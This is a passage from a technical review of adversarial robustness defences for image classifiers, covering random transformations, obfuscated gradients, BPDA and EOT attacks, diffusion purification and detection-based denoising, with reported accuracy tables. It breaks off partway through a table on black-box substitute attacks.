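The defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relies on randomness alone. It enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. A picture of width r can go in (331 − r + 1)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position in total. The network needs no retraining, and an Inception-v3 with the defence still correctly classified 97.3% of the clean test pictures, all of which it had classified correctly without the defence.

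The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy against three attackers. The first was unaware of the defence, the second targeted the network combined with a single fixed pattern, and the third targeted it combined with 21 fixed patterns at once. The defence then drew a fresh random pattern when classifying the attacked images.

| Attacker's target | FGSM at 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
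| Original network | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

In a public contest in 2017, the defence combined with an adversarially trained network came second of 107 entries with a score of 0.924, while that network alone came 56th with 0.773. But every entry faced the same adversarial images, so the contest did not include an attack designed for this defence.

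The last row of the table shows that accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell by more than a third when the attack covered 21 patterns instead of one. This suggests that an attacker who covered more patterns would do better still, but Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on all 12,528 as "computationally impossible".

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, so that an attacker cannot follow gradients through it. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients and showed that an attacker can get round both properties.

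*Shattered gradients* are gradients that are missing or wrong. Rounding pixel values to eight levels causes them, because a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker learns nothing from it.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness in the defence. The attacker computes a gradient for one random crop, but the defence classifies a different crop, for which the best direction to perturb the picture may be different.

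*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defence passes the image through a very long computation. The gradient is a product of factors from each step, and a hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, while a hundred factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000. This mainly affects purification, which may run an optimisation or a generative model many times.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but substitutes something differentiable on the backward pass. Since g(x) ≈ x for most transformations g, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1 and use

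∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker transforms the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed picture and applies that gradient to the original. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. If the transformation's output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker needs another differentiable function that approximates the transformation. Using the approximation on the forward pass too makes the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

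For stochastic gradients, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which raises the average loss over the random draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by drawing several transformations t at every step and averaging their gradients. Suppose that five draws give gradients of 0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.6 and 0.4 for one pixel. Their average is 0.1, so the attacker should raise the pixel value, although the second draw alone would have led them to lower it. The attacker needs only a sample of the 12,528 patterns for this estimate.

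### What was left of the defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked the five transformations of Guo and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, trying to make the classifier assign each picture a randomly chosen wrong class. They used EOT against cropping, used BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and combined the two against total-variation minimisation and quilting. The attack succeeded on every picture, and the strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

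The perturbations were also small. Guo and colleagues measure a perturbation by dividing its L2 norm by that of the image, and the attack needed a ratio of only 0.01. If the root-mean-square pixel value is about 0.5, that is a root-mean-square change of about 1.3/255. The comparison with ensemble adversarial training used a ratio of 0.06.

Xie and colleagues' defence, random resizing and padding, also failed. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues counted a picture as misclassified only if the network got it wrong in all ten random draws, so an unlucky draw can't explain the result.

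They also attacked thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.34 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. Its inventors wanted to turn a smooth quantity into steps to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.031. BPDA, which used sloping lines in place of the steps, reduced this to 0%.

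With adversarial training added, the reported accuracy was 80%, but BPDA lowered it to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%. The combination probably did worse because it was trained against a weak attack and so never learned to resist a strong one. The original evaluation already showed that its white-box attack was missing adversarial examples, because a transfer attack had reduced accuracy further, to 67%. A white-box attacker can use transferred examples too, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack.

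These defences were among nine accepted at one conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training.

### Was averaging even necessary?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated several of these attacks without EOT, using one fresh random draw at each step. They changed only the number of steps and the step size.

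| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success | Gradients computed without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

An attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible took 200 gradient computations per picture. The attackers in their own tests had used patterns fixed in advance, and the perturbations fitted those patterns too closely. When an ordinary iterative attack uses a new pattern at each step, the perturbation gradually accumulates changes that work across many patterns, so the attack already does some averaging.

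EOT does help when a defence is random enough. Gao and colleagues tested it on networks that add strong Gaussian noise to the picture, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Using 1,000 gradient computations in both cases, the attack forced the chosen class 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten noise draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

### A barrage of transformations

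*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduces BaRT, a defence with 25 transformations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts these into groups such as JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. For each image, BaRT selects several transformations at random and applies them in a random order with random strengths. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of ordered selections of k transformations from n as n!/(n − k)!. Choosing five of the 25 gives about 6.4 million sequences, before counting the different strengths.

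Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack and tested attack budgets of up to 32/255. An automatically generated summary from NVIDIA gives the accuracy as 57.1%, counting an image as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. Dividing by 24 gives about 2.4% for the earlier work, so much of the relative improvement is due to that low baseline.

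Raff and colleagues used an adaptive attack that combined EOT with BPDA. Since the identity function is a poor approximation of a swirl or a crop, they trained a small network to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through these networks. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT to check whether the imitations were good enough. They built one version with nearly all the transformations and another with only the differentiable ones. They tested both on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255.

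| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, nearly all transformations | Accuracy, differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

BaRT's evaluation used the right kind of attack but carried it out poorly, because its imitation networks worked worse than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but a crop can move pixels much further. The networks were also trained on untransformed pictures, but during an attack they receive pictures that other transformations have already changed. And when several imitation networks are used in a row, one bad one can spoil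 the whole gradient.

A fairer test would use the best random defence anyone can build. Sitawarin and colleagues assembled 33 transformations, replaced those that had no gradient with smooth versions, and used an automated search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one. Their defence averages the network's class probabilities over many transformed copies of a picture. They also designed a stronger attack with a different loss and a better optimiser, and they attribute its strength to the lower variance of its gradients.

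| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, almost all of the apparent robustness came from testing with weak attacks. AutoAttack, the usual standard for fixed models, was the weakest of the three attacks on both datasets, even with EOT added. On CIFAR-10, the defence still kept 29.9% accuracy, but this is well below the 45.8% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept under 20-step PGD at the same budget.

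Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the defended network on adversarial examples from their new attack. They report a large gain in their abstract, but in their introduction they say the training was ineffective because the attack was too weak to produce useful training examples. The results on CIFAR-10 were more promising but still worse than those of adversarial training without random transformations.

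### When the network learns to ignore the transformation

Heavy random transformations make pictures hard to classify, so developers retrain the network on transformed pictures. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defence. Suppose that training succeeds perfectly and the network gives every picture x the same class with or without the transformation:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every t and every x

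An adversarial example is also a picture, so the network misclassifies it with or without the transformation. The defence then does nothing.

Gao and colleagues work this out for a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in which each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution centred on its label with variance 1. The best classifier takes the sign of the input, and the attacker can shift the input by up to ε. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Before retraining, the classifier still puts the boundary at 0, which is now in the wrong place. Retraining moves it to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then averages out the noise. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these figures:

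| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. By that measure, the noise helps at first, and the benefit shrinks as clean accuracy recovers. But here the noise lowers robust accuracy in the usual sense, which is the product of the two columns before it. The defence looks effective only because the classifier makes more mistakes before the attack, and the inputs it still gets right are on average harder to attack.

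Their experiments on Imagenette follow the same pattern. They applied up to six BaRT transformations and attacked at 8/255. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Networks that add Gaussian noise also became easier to attack as they adapted to the noise, although the effect was less extreme.

The argument is strongest for a network that ignores the transformation on every picture. Real training teaches it to do so only on ordinary pictures, so a defence could in principle disrupt adversarial pictures without affecting ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues suggest pursuing this, and purification attempts something similar. They also accept that randomness can hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries. The tuned defence on CIFAR-10 is an intermediate case, since its network had learned the transformations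 and still kept 29.9% accuracy, but a stronger attack might lower that figure too.

### Changing the pixel values of a whole dataset

A transformation can also affect robustness when developers apply it to the whole dataset before training. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) observed that networks classify clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images about equally well, but adversarial training works far better on MNIST, even against much larger perturbations. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while CIFAR-10 pixels span the whole range. Ding and colleagues therefore made each dataset's pixel values more like the other's without changing what the pictures showed.

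For CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1 with a saturation function:

x̂ = ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) + ½

At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and at p = ∞ every pixel becomes 0 or 1. New networks were then trained and attacked on each version, with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation p | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training |
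|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between p = 2 and p = 16, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell by about two percentage points, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose by 36 points. Blurring the MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, it was 98.1% on purely black and white digits, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most blurred version, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks stayed between 98.5% and 99.3%. Making CIFAR-10 pictures brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy considerably, so the same training method could give different robustness on datasets from two cameras with different exposure settings.

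The theory allows for such differences. An invertible transformation loses no information, so it leaves the best possible clean accuracy unchanged, but it can move the classes closer together or further apart relative to ε. Ding and colleagues compare two problems in which d pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the class depends on whether one particular value exceeds ½, an attacker can change the answer for a fraction 2ε of pictures, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. If it depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds d/2, the fraction is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²), or about 92% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at the same ε.

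The results on real pictures were harder to explain. Allowing the attack to push pixels beyond the permitted range made almost no difference, so the robustness does not seem to come mainly from saturated pixels lying at the edge of that range, where the attacker has less room. Larger distances between classes went along with higher robustness, but versions of MNIST with the same distance still differed, with 91.3% of predictions surviving the attack in one version and 98.6% in another.

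This doesn't make saturation a defence, because Ding and colleagues applied the perturbation budget after saturation. With p = 16, a pixel value of 0.49 becomes 0.19 and a value of 0.51 becomes 0.81. To turn one pixel into the other, an attacker needs a change of 156/255 in the saturated picture but only 5/255 in the original. Saturation used as preprocessing would therefore greatly amplify some small perturbations.

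### Stating the budget before normalisation

The same problem arises with the routine rescaling that most networks apply to their inputs. Normalisation subtracts a constant m from each pixel value and divides by another constant s. For a perturbation δ,

(x + δ − m)/s − (x − m)/s = δ/s

The subtraction in normalisation cancels out, but dividing by s also divides the perturbation, so a budget of ε on the 0 to 1 scale becomes ε/s. Scaling pixels to run from −1 to 1 means dividing by ½, so the numerical budget has to double to allow the same change.

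| Scale of the pixel values | Number that allows a change of 8/255 | What a budget of 0.0314 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0314 | 8/255 |
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03/255 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0627 | 4/255 |
| Divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 0.1255 | 2/255 |

A researcher who applies a budget of 8/255 to inputs between −1 and 1 runs an attack at half the intended strength, which makes any defence look better. Mistakes on the 0 to 255 scale are easier to notice, because a budget of 0.03 is too small to alter an 8-bit image at all. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) still uses that scale, writing ε = 8 for a change of 8/255.

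Normalisation can also make the budget uneven. If a network divides red, green and blue by different standard deviations, a single budget applied afterwards allows a different change in each colour. Some CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Ding and colleagues, divide each picture by its own standard deviation. A budget of 0.1 applied after that step would allow a change of 0.01 in a picture whose standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.03 in one where it is 0.3. Researchers avoid both problems by treating normalisation as the network's first layer and limiting the change to the original pixels.

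Wrong input scaling can distort results even when the attack has no per-pixel budget. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) re-examined an attack that pastes a patterned patch into video frames to mislead networks that estimate motion. The original evaluation scaled the frames from −1 to 1, but the networks were trained on frames scaled from 0 to 1 with the average colour subtracted. With the correct scaling, one network's average error under the largest patch fell from 197.0 pixels to 52.0, and its error without an attack fell from 14.5 to 11.5.

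## Do methods that optimise or learn the correction do better?

An input transformation such as JPEG compression makes the same kind of change to every image, attacked or not. Purification instead computes a correction to each image, and model adaptation computes a correction to the network. These corrections might remove more of the perturbation and less of the detail the classifier needs, but they are harder to test.

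### Correcting the picture or the network

A defence that Alfarra and colleagues published in 2022 is a simple example of purification. The network first classifies the picture as usual, which gives a provisional class ŷ. The defence then takes two gradient steps that make the network more confident in that class:

x ← x − α · ∇ₓ L(θ, x, ŷ)

The network classifies the altered picture and returns the result. Attacks lower the network's confidence in its original answer, and these steps are meant to reverse that effect. But if an attack has already succeeded, the predicted label ŷ is wrong, and the steps only make the network more confident in its mistake.

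In 2021, Chen, Li and Zhang adapted the network instead. They first passed clean pictures through it and found, for each layer, a small set of directions that accounts for most of the variation in the activations. When a new picture arrives, the defence measures how far each layer's activations lie from what those directions can represent. It treats this distance as damage from an attack and uses a few steps of gradient descent to find offsets that reduce it. The network then classifies the picture with the offsets added to its activations.

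### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues attacked nine defences on CIFAR-10, choosing a suitable attack for each. The table names each defence by its first author. The budget was 8/255, except for Chen's defence, where it was 2/255. The last column shows how long the network takes to classify a picture with the defence, relative to the same network without it.

| Defence | Corrects | Claimed accuracy | Measured accuracy | Network underneath | Time |
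|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Network | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen | Network | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| B. Wu | Picture | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra | Picture | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi | Picture | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian | Picture | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang | Picture | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | Picture | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
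| Yoon | Picture | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every defence did worse than its developers had claimed. Five of them used a network that was already robust, and four of those (Kang, B. Wu, Hwang and Mao) made it less robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. The one-point loss for Mao's defence is uncertain, because Croce and colleagues had to run it on batches of 50 pictures instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Only Yoon's defence made a fragile network much more robust.

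### Why the original tests were too easy

Some developers ran AutoAttack on the undefended network and then tested the defended one on the resulting pictures. AutoAttack returns the original picture by default when it fails, and the undefended networks were already robust, so most of the pictures in these tests were clean. Croce and colleagues instead used a version of PGD that returns the picture with the highest loss even when the attack fails. Against Kang's defence, this lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

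Yoon's defence purifies a picture by adding noise and removing it in ten steps with a generative model, then averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs. The original test used BPDA, which treated the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged. This approximation was unnecessary because an attacker can compute gradients through the whole procedure. When Croce and colleagues did so, averaging over 200 random draws at each step, ten attack steps reduced accuracy to 33.7%.

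Shi's defence changes the image until the network gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. In the original tests, single-step FGSM often did more damage than PGD, which was a warning sign because PGD takes many steps and should be the stronger attack. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from all the intermediate images, so that their attack pushed each one towards a misclassification. This reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

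Alfarra's defence makes the network highly confident almost everywhere, which leaves very small gradients and misleads any attack that relies on confidence scores. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, reduced the accuracy of both the defended and undefended networks to 66.6%. Even 66.6% overestimates their robustness, since adversarial examples built on the undefended network lowered the accuracy of both to 63.7%.

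On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Hwang's defence did raise robust accuracy, from 10.5% to 29.1% at a perturbation budget of 12/255. A longer attack reduced this to 25.0%, and Croce and colleagues got more than 40% with standard adversarial training.

### Diffusion purification

Later purifiers follow the same plan as Yoon's, with better generative models. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise from them. DiffPure first adds noise to the input:

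x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the operator adds more noise. With a = 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixels to between −1 and 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The operator can train the diffusion model on clean pictures alone and doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

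The operator has to choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the image's content, as Lee and Kim explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). *ADBM* (2024) reports that increasing the noise steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't correct damage to an image's colours.

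Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a computation as long as diffusion purification is difficult to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness, and the memory needed to store every intermediate result. BPDA avoids the memory problem but works badly here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a diffusion purifier, unlike JPEG compression or blurring, substantially changes even clean pictures. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but only approximates the gradient.

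Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient using checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image after each purification step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time from the saved images and multiplying the gradients together. This roughly doubles the running time, but GPU memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

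### One purification or many?

DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same picture can be classified correctly one time and wrongly the next. Suppose an attacked picture is misclassified after 20% of purifications. A test with one purification will usually count it as correct, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If the system instead purifies the picture ten times and takes a majority vote, the chance that more than half the results are wrong is about 0.6%.

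Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing a single purification underestimates the risk from repeated submissions, and designed an attack that concentrates on the purifications easiest to exploit. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in earlier teams' gradient code, including DiffHammer's, and repeated the attacks with corrected gradients. The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on the attack and on the rule for counting a picture as correct.

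| Gradients | Rule for a correct answer | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Average of 50 purifications | 86.1% | Du and colleagues |
| Adjoint method | One purification | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| DiffAttack | Average of 50 purifications | 61.6% | Du and colleagues |
| Exact | Average of 50 purifications | 41.8% | Du and colleagues |
| Exact | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% | Kassis and colleagues |
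| Exact | All 10 purifications correct | 17.2% | Kassis and colleagues |
| DiffHammer, corrected | All 10 purifications correct | 10.2% | Kassis and colleagues |

Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier, and each team tested only a few hundred pictures, so small differences mean little. Still, two independent implementations of the exact gradient both give about 40% accuracy when the system combines many purifications. Nie and colleagues' figure was therefore about 30 points too high. If the system purifies only once, an attacker who gets ten attempts can reduce accuracy to between 10% and 17%. Combining purifications protects against this, but it multiplies the running time of an already slow method.

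Results on ImageNet at 4/255 are similar. Using only 100 images, Du and colleagues measured 22% with a ResNet-50, compared with the reported 40.9%, and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, compared with the reported 44.4%. For the WideResNet, Kassis and colleagues measured 29.7% with a majority vote over eight purifications and 12.1% when all eight had to be correct.

Attacks using approximate gradients had overstated robustness even more for an older kind of purifier. It uses an energy-based model, a network that gives lower scores to more realistic pictures, and moves the input towards lower scores in 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.8% under BPDA, which approximates gradients, but 6.1% under Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack.

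### Why a diffusion model doesn't restore the clean picture

DiffPure is based on the idea that a diffusion model's output should look like the clean pictures it was trained on, whatever the input. Kassis and colleagues argue that this fails because the denoising network is also open to attack. An attacker who computes gradients through the purifier can find inputs that steer the denoising towards pictures the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes what this attack optimises, and the evidence that it succeeds comes from their experiments. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports part of the argument, finding that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and more often weaken or redirect its effect.

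MimicDiffusion takes the idea further by generating a new picture from noise and using the input only to guide the process. It reached about 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, but the attack used there missed the gradient through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software doesn't compute by default. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, accuracy with a majority vote over 128 purifications was 25.8%, lower than DiffPure's in their tests. Only 2.7% of pictures were classified correctly all 128 times.

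Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack without a per-pixel budget. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them with a measure of visible difference. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack also reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.8%, so the weakness isn't unique to purification.

The purifier also needs to be trained on suitable images. Du and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model, and robust accuracy was 35.5% when the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10 but 7.7% when it was trained on photographs of food.

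### Learned prompts for phase and amplitude

Some recent methods learn the correction in advance, which makes them much faster than diffusion. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works with an image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves. The amplitude (strength) of the waves mostly carries texture, while their phase (position) carries the outlines of objects.

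Xu and colleagues first tested which of the two matters more. An ordinary network classified none of their attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. When they put back the clean image's phases, accuracy rose to 47.8%, whereas putting back the amplitudes raised it only to 13.4%. A real defence doesn't have the clean image, so their method, PAP, learns a fixed correction (a "prompt") to the phases and another to the amplitudes for each class:

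x′ = F⁻¹( phase(x) + p_phase, amplitude(x) + w · p_amplitude )

F⁻¹ turns the corrected waves back into an image, and w is a weight learned during training. For ordinarily trained networks, w was 0, so the defence corrected only the phases.

The classifier stays fixed, but training the prompts requires adversarial examples, which Xu and colleagues made with ten steps of PGD. The prompts must help the network classify both clean and attacked images correctly without changing the images too much. At test time, the network classifies the image once, the defence adds the prompts for the predicted class, and the network classifies the result. After a successful attack, the first prediction is wrong, so the prompts for one class are also trained to work on images of another.

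With PAP, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 0%, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.1%. This attack apparently didn't account for the prompts. Blurring the attacked images, without prompts, raised accuracy to 25.9%, so many of these adversarial examples were easy to disrupt.

Xu and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that includes the prompts, and retrained the prompts against it. Accuracy fell from 28.0% after 20 attack steps to 17.6% after 40, which suggests that more steps would lower it further. The attack also assumed that the defence would use the prompts for the image's true class, although the real system uses those for the predicted class. An attack that followed the real procedure could be stronger, so 17.6% is a loose upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack.

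### Denoising only when a test raises an alarm

Purification often lowers clean accuracy because it also alters pictures that nobody has attacked. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *One Stone, Two Birds*, tried to avoid this by testing for an attack first. Their defence, DAD, compares a batch of test pictures with a reference set of clean ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two groups are:

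MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are clean pictures, z and z′ are test pictures, and k measures the similarity of two pictures. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.7 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. If the clean and test pictures have the same distribution, the expected result is 0. When the result is below a threshold, DAD sends the whole batch to an ordinary classifier. Otherwise, it adds random noise to the pictures and passes them through a denoising network before classifying them.

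Both the similarity measure and the denoiser need adversarial examples in training. Zhang and colleagues tuned the similarity measure to separate clean pictures from attacked ones, then trained the denoiser to make attacked pictures resemble clean ones and be classified correctly. Training for CIFAR-10 took less than an hour on two graphics processors, and the finished system classified 10,000 pictures in 32 seconds on one processor.

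They reported 94.2% clean and 67.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 78.6% and 53.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. The denoiser provides the robustness. Applying it to every CIFAR-10 picture gave 85.1% clean and 71.8% robust accuracy, so adding the test raises clean accuracy by about nine points and lowers robust accuracy by about four.

An attacker only has to make the MMD small to pass the test, and pictures that pass may still do harm. Zhang and colleagues argue that the test is hard to evade, because a classifier's error on attacked pictures is at most its error on clean ones plus the distance between the two distributions, so pictures close enough to pass would do little harm. But their theorem uses a different distance, which can be large when the MMD is small.

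Their adaptive attack doesn't try to do this. At each step it changes the pictures to increase

MMD² + 0.01 · L

where L is the classification loss. This makes the batch easier to detect, while an attacker trying to evade the test would subtract the first term. The ImageNet results show why that matters. With thresholds from 0.010 to 0.025, robust accuracy was 53.8%, but at 0.030 it was 0.5%. The attacked batches evidently scored between 0.025 and 0.030, and once they passed the test, the classifier behind it had no protection. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.020, so an attacker would have to lower the score by at most about a third to get the same result. The 53.8% therefore says little about robustness to an attacker who tries to evade the test.

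An attacker who controls only a few pictures may not even need to lower the score. DAD needs batches of about 100 pictures to work reliably, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it often treats a mostly clean batch as entirely clean. When a tenth of each CIFAR-10 batch was adversarial, overall accuracy was 91.2%, which means that about 65% of the attacked pictures were classified correctly if the clean ones kept their usual accuracy. The attacked pictures were probably built to fool the denoiser, because an ordinary classifier should get almost none right when an attack targets it directly. An attacker who expected the batch to pass the test would target the bare classifier instead.

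*USAD*, a 2026 paper on detecting attacked batches, identifies another weakness of the MMD, which is that it poorly captures two typical signs of adversarial examples: an abnormal spread of features and instability under small changes. A better test would make evasion harder, but any image that passed it would still reach an unprotected classifier.

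## How do these defences fare when the attacker cannot see inside the model?

Companies that offer image classification as a service usually keep the network's parameters secret, so outsiders can use only transfer and query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts images on a substitute network, and they fool the target if the two networks are similar enough. A query attack depends on accurate answers from the target. Random noise can make those answers unreliable but still do almost nothing to stop an image crafted on a substitute.

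### Transfer and batch normalisation

The transfer tests by Galloway and colleagues agreed with their white-box results. Benz and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on a network with batch normalisation fool other networks less often than examples built on a network without it. This fits their view that batch normalisation encourages fragile features, if such features differ more between networks than robust ones do.

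Lower transferability gives a defender little protection, because the attacker chooses the substitute and can leave the layer out.

### Substitutes trained on the defence's own answers

*Beware the Black-Box* tests nine defences against two attackers who each train a small substitute network. The weaker attacker uses the original training pictures with their true labels and never contacts the target. The stronger one replaces the labels with the defence's own answers, so that the substitute learns to imitate the defence. After each round of training, this attacker adds a shifted copy of every picture, asks the defence to label the copies and trains again:

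X ← X ∪ { x + 0.1 · sign(∇ₓ s(x)) }

Here s(x) is the substitute's score for the class that the defence returned. The collection doubles each round, so an attacker who starts with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures has 400,000 labelled pictures by the fourth round. This takes many queries, but the attacker can then use the same substitute to attack any number of pictures.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under MIM, the transfer attack that did the most damage to the undefended network. Odds and BUZz can refuse to classify a suspicious image, and a refusal counts as correct here.

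| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Substitute trained on true labels | Substitute trained on the defence's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| ADP (networks trained to disagree) | +1.5 | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| k-WTA (discontinuous activations) | −5.3 | 38.5% | 13.5% |
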